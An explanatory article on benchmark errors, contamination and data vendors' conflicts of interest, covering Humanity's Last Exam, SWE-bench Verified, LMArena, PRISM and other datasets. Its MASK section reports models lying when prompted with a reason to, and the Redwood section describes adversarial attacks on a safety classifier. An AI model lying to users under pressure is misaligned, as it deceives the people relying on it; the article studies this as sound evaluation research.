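The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship to everyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the 2,500 public questions, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

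A question could go forward only if leading models failed to answer it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. This filter concentrates mistakes, because a model usually "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, they would account for 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%.

Human reviewers then had to catch these errors. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. Their main job was to check that questions followed the guidelines.

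In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Using its own literature-search agent and independent experts, it found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation (Ríos 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more precise figure. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it is probably solid at room temperature.

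The organisers had audited the exam before releasing it. Students from leading American universities worked through 200 questions, and the organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults across the dataset, then repeated the process with another 200. Auditors and authors discussed disputed answers until they agreed. The estimated disagreement rate was 15.4%, with a margin of about five percentage points from sampling alone. After FutureHouse published its audit, a separate review by several experts found a rate of 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's, if a question counted as disputed when even one expert dissented.

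Phan and colleagues also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature. That is a reasonable defence of an individual question, but it also means outsiders can't check the answer. They add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, so an auditor looking for a perfect answer may reject a fair question.

FutureHouse's 29% error rate applies to two subjects that make up about 18% of the exam, and not to mathematics, which makes up 41%. The 15.4% rate is a better estimate for the whole public set. If models never matched an incorrect answer key, the best score of 57.9% would correspond to about 68% on the questions with correct keys. Errors do not yet prevent models from improving, but a gap of half a point between two models means very little.

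### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source Python programs and runs hidden software tests on the result. Some tests rejected good fixes, so OpenAI hired experienced programmers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500 tasks and released them in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes them as a "human-validated subset".

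Many faults survived this review. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found material problems in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
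- In 26, the tests covered features that the description had not requested.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose to examine the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to all 500. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the full set, so the overall rate is at least that high. The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 passed them consistently, but some of their tests could be too lenient.

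OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a feature described in the program's later release notes but not in the task.

Newer results strengthen this suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.2%, so it fails about nine of the 500 tasks and must pass at least 73 of the 82 faulty ones. Either it is very good at guessing what the hidden tests require, or it has learned those requirements from public code.

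| Auditor | Sample | Faulty or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 chemistry and biology questions | About 29% |
| Exam organisers | 200 questions from the whole exam | 15.4% |
| Exam organisers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| OpenAI | 138 programming tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had screened itself, and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which comes from the vendor Scale. It found some contamination in the public part too, but less than in SWE-bench Verified.

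### Selling the test and the lessons

Mercor advertises training data on the same page as its benchmark results. It offers more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, "ready to train on today". The tasks come from the same network of experts that writes its tests. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, also co-wrote *APEX-Agents* (2026).

A vendor that sells training data and also builds benchmarks gains when a test exposes a weakness that its data can fix, so it may choose subjects or difficulty levels with sales in mind. The labs it ranks are also its customers. Even if it never sells a test task, experts who write both the test and the training data may use the same habits in both, such as a preferred layout for a financial model. A lab that bought the data would then have an advantage on the test that didn't carry over to other work.

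According to Backlist's *@mercor_ai*, Mercor publicised an experiment in which training on APEX-Agents raised the benchmark pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 5% to 25%. If Mercor tested the model on tasks it had not trained on, the model learned something general about such work. Otherwise it may have learned the answers. An independent test of the same professions would be the best way to tell, particularly if it compared models from labs that had bought Mercor's data with models from labs that had not.

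Mercor describes the connection between evaluation and training data as an advantage. 虎嗅网 reports that Mercor's new research department aims to cover the full cycle from evaluation to data to post-training. A vendor that knows where models fail can produce more useful training data. The same article mentions unconfirmed reports of companies buying test questions to improve their rankings, but it doesn't accuse Mercor of this.

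Scale AI's position is more complicated because Meta owns 49% of it, and Meta's models lead both Scale tests in the table. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since Claude Opus 5.5 is only half a point behind on Humanity's Last Exam, and Meta's Muse Wonder also leads on DeepSWE, which another company made. But Scale helped pay for Humanity's Last Exam, and its staff co-wrote the *Nature* paper about it, which declares no competing interests. Readers would have benefited from knowing that Scale sells expert-written data.

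The best defence of vendors is that few others would pay for such tests. At Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour, hiring one professional for each of the 33 worlds in APEX-Agents would have cost roughly $110,000–220,000, before anyone wrote a task or rubric. Many university groups could not afford that. Humanity's Last Exam collected 2,500 questions with $500,000 in prizes, but academics are more willing to write a short question for credit than to spend two weeks simulating a merger.

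This justifies having vendors build tests, but not letting them verify their own results. A foundation or government could pay a vendor to recruit experts and have someone else choose the subjects and run the evaluations. Labs could also fund tests jointly, although the vendor that recruited the experts would still learn what the labs wanted to measure.

### Letting the public vote

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on votes from visitors instead of paid experts. Visitors type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Visitors keep supplying new prompts, which limits contamination, but they may prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one.

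*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) objected that a few large companies could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also found that large companies' models appeared in more comparisons, which gave those companies more data about what voters ask and like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

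LMArena replied that any developer could request private tests, and that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more models. It also rejected the researchers' simulation of the effect because the simulation assumed that the models were equally good. If they differ, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Votes on a released model also gradually correct a score that was too high by luck. However, the Llama 4 model that had ranked near the top was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version. LMArena changed its rules afterward.

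### Safeguards

Keeping a test set private protects it only until someone uses it to evaluate a closed model, because the tester must send the tasks to the lab's servers, where the lab could keep them. When Scale launched its leaderboards, it said it would restrict entries from developers that might already have seen the prompts. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and adding marker text so that labs can filter them out of training data.

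It can also be unclear which parts of a benchmark are private. Mercor writes on its APEX-Agents page that the entire dataset is open, but further down that the full task set stays private. The second statement also appears on Mercor's page for the whole APEX family, so it may refer to other tests.

Another safeguard is to write new tasks for an old test and compare the scores. Mercor wrote 50 new tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.9% on the original tasks but 78.7% on the new ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% on both. If the new tasks were just harder, both models should have done worse, so contamination may explain part of Fable 5's drop. But chance typically shifts a score on 50 tasks by five or six points, and Mercor's page lists only the models that did best on the new tasks.

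New tasks can also differ in difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, Mercor reports scores 36 to 40 points lower on the new tasks for every model it compares on both sets. This looks more like a result of harder new tasks than of models having memorised the old ones. Mercor sells new tasks, so an outside check of their difficulty would be useful.

Benchmark organisers can also pay people to find mistakes. Scale AI ran a bounty programme for errors in Humanity's Last Exam until March 2025, and the organisers plan to keep correcting and extending a version called HLE-Rolling. These methods work only for tasks that outsiders can read. FutureHouse could not have audited a private exam, and a vendor has little reason to publicise faults that nobody else can find. An independent auditor could inspect private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish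 the error rate. The vendor could also reduce overlap with training data by temporarily barring the experts who wrote a test from related training projects, but it would have to compensate them for the lost work.

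## Vendors and academic alignment research

Vendors' annotators worked on other people's benchmarks before vendors began publishing their own. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI made GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems. Freelancers on Upwork wrote the first thousand, and Surge AI, then about a year old, scaled up the work. Writers could use, change or ignore questions suggested by GPT-3. A second worker solved each problem, and OpenAI repaired or discarded it if the two answers differed. A further check on a smaller set found disagreement on 1.7% of problems. The estimated disagreement rate for Humanity's Last Exam was 15.4%, but grade-school arithmetic is much easier to check.

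OpenAI had a model attempt each training problem 100 times and used the workers' answers to mark each attempt right or wrong. It then trained a second model, a verifier, to predict the marks. Letting the verifier pick the best of 100 attempts improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. This was an early form of verifiable reward. OpenAI also published the problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes small models that scored above 80% on the test, partly because they used a verifier trained on the published training problems.

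*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that hired contractors mainly from Surge and Upwork. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, had earlier bought labels from Scale AI for OpenAI. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. The researchers wanted the system to almost never let an injury through. Contractors labeled examples and also attacked the classifier by writing injuries it would let through. The researchers then trained the classifier on these attacks, along with paraphrases by GPT-3. After this training, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new attack with a software aid, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

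The classifier still failed sometimes, and more inventive contractors might have broken it faster. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version every day without saying which.

Surge's workers also compared the finished models in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* later in 2022. Surge had by then supplied workers to two labs and a nonprofit in little more than a year, and readers can't tell whether the same people worked on all three projects.

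An alignment group at Peking University has hired the vendor AIJet Data for at least five projects, including the safety datasets BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that collected 32,459 preference annotations on conversations mixing text and images. AIJet assembled a team of 30 full-time annotators, who earned an estimated $8.56–10.23 an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.66. The researchers wrote the guidelines and checked a fifth of the work but had no direct contact with the annotators, so the wage estimate probably came from AIJet.

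### PRISM and the choice of participants

Prolific gives researchers more control over who takes part. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to study how much the choice of annotators matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

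Participants first described themselves and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what counted as good. Every score links to an anonymised profile, so other researchers can see how the results change with a different group.

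Model rankings change a good deal depending on who rates the models. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. With random samples of 100 people, chance largely determined the order of the top ten models. OpenAI had only about 40 annotators for InstructGPT, although it trained them to apply a common standard.

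Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. In the American sample, a group of 100 white participants tended to pick a model that did well on average but was worse for non-white participants than the one a representative group would have picked. Even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

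PRISM's participants are all English speakers who use Prolific, and they are still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Its models date from 2023 and were prompted to answer in 50 words or fewer. The model rankings are out of date, but PRISM remains evidence that rankings depend on who does the rating.

### Research that vendors publish

Vendors have their own research teams. Researchers at Scale AI developed the method of training on rubrics, and researchers at Handshake developed a method for writing rubrics automatically. Scale also worked with the Center for AI Safety on MASK, a test of whether models lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge instead. A model is inaccurate, but not lying, when it repeats a false claim that it believes.

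MASK therefore establishes what a model believes before putting it under pressure:

1. The tester asks a neutral question three times, such as whether a drug raises blood pressure. Yes-or-no questions get two indirect follow-ups. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
2. A person has written a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by making it the drug company's press officer.
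3. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them. If the statement contradicts the belief, the model has lied. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy.

None of the 30 models, all now old, was honest in more than 46% of cases. Many responses were evasive, which Ren and colleagues did not count as lying. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' labels 86% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

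The partners published 1,000 examples and withheld 500 to detect models that had been tuned to the public ones. Other researchers have since used the test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate a way of making models more honest by adjusting their internal activity.

Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty probably depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on a model's general ability. This conclusion suits Scale, which sells fine-tuning data, but it also follows fairly naturally from the correlations, and anyone can rerun the public examples on a new model.

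Mercor's research is more closely tied to what it sells. Its experiment training a model on APEX-Agents helps researchers who want to know whether models learn from expert-written tasks, but it also gives customers a reason to buy such tasks from Mercor.

Vendors sometimes publish results that are inconvenient for them, as Scale did when it found that rubrics written by models worked about as well as those written by physicians. The greater worry is the experiments they don't publish, since outsiders might never hear about it if training on a vendor's data made no difference.

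### From Stanford to Snorkel AI

Snorkel AI began as a Stanford University project that aimed to make hand labeling largely unnecessary. Alexander Ratner, Christopher Ré and their colleagues asked experts to write rules, which they called labeling functions, instead of judging examples one at a time. To find chatbot answers that give unsafe medical advice, an expert might write one rule that flags any answer naming a pair of drugs on a list of bad combinations, and another that flags any answer giving a dose without mentioning a doctor. A rule can abstain when it doesn't apply, and using it to label more answers takes little extra work.

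Such rules are often wrong and contradict one another. Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is without any correct answers, from how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules always vote "safe" or "unsafe", both labels are equally common, and the rules make their mistakes independently. If rule i is right with probability pᵢ, let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Then for any two rules

2 · P(rules i and j agree) − 1 = aᵢ · aⱼ

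Call the left-hand side cᵢⱼ, which the data reveals. Three rules give three such equations, and solving them for the first rule gives

a₁ = √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃)

provided that the rules do better than chance. In an invented example, rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first rule is right 90% of the time. The other two come out at 80% and 70%.

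Snorkel then weights each vote by the log-odds that the rule is right. If the first rule votes "unsafe" and the others vote "safe", a simple majority would call the answer safe. The weighted votes total 2.20 for "unsafe" and 2.23 for "safe", so Snorkel labels the answer about 51% safe. A model trained on many such labels can learn to recognise unsafe answers that no rule mentions.

Snorkel has the same weakness as peer prediction. If two rules rely on the same misleading keyword, they will often agree, and the method will count their shared error as evidence of accuracy. Snorkel can account for this dependence, but only if someone suspects it or it can be detected in the data.

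The researchers founded the company in 2019. It first sold software based on this approach but now sells expert-made datasets. Rules work well for sorting existing text into categories, but language models can now do this from a plain instruction. Rules are much less useful for inventing a task that a leading model fails. Rubrics still use the underlying idea, because an expert states a standard once and a machine applies it many times.

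### What universities can afford

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Paying 1,500 people therefore cost about £15,750, or roughly $20,000, before Prolific's fees. Lambert described a typical lab contract as about $500,000, which would cover participant pay for about 25 such studies.

| Dataset | Made by | Annotators | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyAlign | University of Waterloo, ServiceNow, Mila | 599, through Prolific | 1,350 comparisons, 3,516 annotations |
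| INTERMT | Peking University and a Hong Kong partner | 30, through AIJet Data | 32,459 preference annotations |
| PRISM | University of Oxford and partners | 1,500, through Prolific | 68,371 scored responses |
| HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA | Over 6,400, through Scale AI and Translated | 40,476 comparisons |
| Llama 2 | Meta | No figure | About 1.4 million comparisons |

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset about what AI agents should keep private when they write messages for their users. Two or more people judged each comparison and explained their reasons, which produces more information per item than a single click. Turning PRISM's scores into pairwise verdicts would give at most about 67,000 comparisons, around a twentieth of Meta's roughly 1.4 million. At $1 to $10 per label, Meta's comparisons would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

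Researchers who study labs' products often need the labs' help as well as money to pay people for feedback. PRISM, for example, relied on a Meta grant, computing support from Microsoft, and access or credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

Still, a well-funded outside group can buy simple labels in bulk. Redwood's datasets contain about 390,000 labeled story excerpts, more than twice the number of comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Labelers needed no special training to decide whether a character got hurt. Expert work costs far more, although model-written drafts can reduce the price. The physicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues corrected a whole set of medical rubrics for less than PRISM's participants earned.

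Even with larger budgets, universities would not have the preference data that labs keep private. Without it, outside researchers can test a finished model but can't retrain it on the same labels with one thing changed. They can't check, for example, whether a model flatters users because annotators rewarded flattery, or whether keeping annotators' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote would have produced a different model. They also can't repeat PRISM's analysis to find out whose preferences the model learned. Releasing the model's weights would not solve these problems, because many different sets of labels could have led to similar behaviour.

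Researchers rely on the few public datasets. Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI feedback, Xu and colleagues' test of targeted labeling, and two studies of sycophancy all used Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. About 20 people made most of those comparisons. Much of what outsiders believe about human feedback may therefore reflect the habits of a small group of crowdworkers who judged now-obsolete models.

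### Volunteers

Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argued in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a few labs had monopolised good feedback data, and that this held back alignment research in particular. OpenAssistant tried to make more of this data available by relying on unpaid volunteers. More than 13,500 of them contributed to a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which language models wrote about 8,600. Some volunteers played the user and others the assistant, and they rated messages and ranked competing replies.

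Volunteers competed for points and places on leaderboards instead of receiving wages. They earned more points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points when others marked them as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" that listed the people with the most complaints against them. But volunteers chose the work that interested them, and so many wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers selected prompts by lottery. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the first message and only 10,968 were complete.

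A small number of enthusiasts contributed much of the data. Among 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Because of where it was posted, the survey may describe the most active members better than volunteers in general. A vendor can pay to recruit people a volunteer project lacks, such as older women or speakers of a particular language.

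Another weakness of the rankings was that volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas a reward model has to score replies written by a language model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this mismatch is partly why RLHF improved their models on some tests but not others. The volunteers worked for free, but companies donated the computing power.

Even so, anyone may use the data, and the project published its guidelines in full, which most labs have never done. Volunteers are a reasonable source of everyday conversation and opinion, but a project that needs 30 cardiologists for a month would struggle to find them as volunteers.

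### Looking at the trade from outside

Academics also study vendors without the vendors' cooperation. They have surveyed workers in Egypt, audited labs' documents, used privacy law to obtain moderators' contracts, and asked 155 researchers about crowdworkers who use chatbots. But they can't see pay records, rejection rates or the labels themselves.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, applied similar scrutiny to their own field, natural language processing (NLP). They searched papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one journal for terms such as "human evaluation", and identified 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to record which details each paper gave. On 41 papers that people had also coded, its answers matched the agreed ones about as well as two people's answers matched each other.

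| Detail reported | 2018–21 | 2022–25 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How annotators were recruited | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Their expertise | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Whether they were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Guidelines others can read | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| An exact pay rate | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |

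Reporting scores were rising before the field introduced its checklist in 2022 and rose more slowly afterwards, so the checklist doesn't seem to have caused a jump. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model gave fewer details than papers that built a dataset. This is unfortunate for alignment research, where the main result is often that people preferred one model's answers to another's.

The rates may be somewhat inflated, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation prominently. A few figures also depend on the coding rules. For instance, Gemini was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. The use of experts also rose, so this rule accounts for some of the apparent rise in education reporting, from 22% to 47% of tasks.

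In the study, crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks to 25%, while a category that includes students, assistants and hired experts grew from 32% to 53%. Some of those people may have come through managed vendors, but the data can't show how many because the study doesn't record which company supplied the annotators. Academic papers are still more open than the labs. They give an exact pay rate for nearly a third of recent tasks, while the labs' recent documents don't give exact rates.

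### When a partnership is worth it

A vendor can save researchers months of recruiting and give them access to people they could not find themselves. It may also share the cost, as Scale did with Humanity's Last Exam. But researchers who use a vendor often don't know firsthand who did the work, and the vendor may prefer a particular result.

How much opaque recruitment matters depends on the research question. For GSM8K, it hardly mattered who wrote a problem, because another person could solve it and catch a mistake. When the subject is people's values, opaque recruitment is a serious flaw. PRISM would have been far less useful if a vendor had supplied 1,500 anonymous scorers without disclosing their backgrounds. INTERMT falls in between, because another expert can check whether an image matches its caption, but not whether 30 full-time workers in one country share the tastes of users elsewhere.

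The vendor's financial interest matters most when the research tests something it sells. A Scale study of whether expert rubrics improve training needs independent replication more than a Scale study of whether models lie does. Replication is possible only if the vendor releases the data, which vendors have a reason to withhold because customers won't pay for exclusive use of a dataset that anyone can download.

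Researchers can settle some of this before signing a contract. They can ask for the right to publish the labels, guidelines and pay rates, along with an anonymous code for each annotator so that others can look for individual habits. They can also keep control of the analysis and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. A vendor may charge more for this. But a university's order is tiny compared with a lab's, and a credit in a widely used dataset is good advertising, so the vendor may risk little by agreeing.
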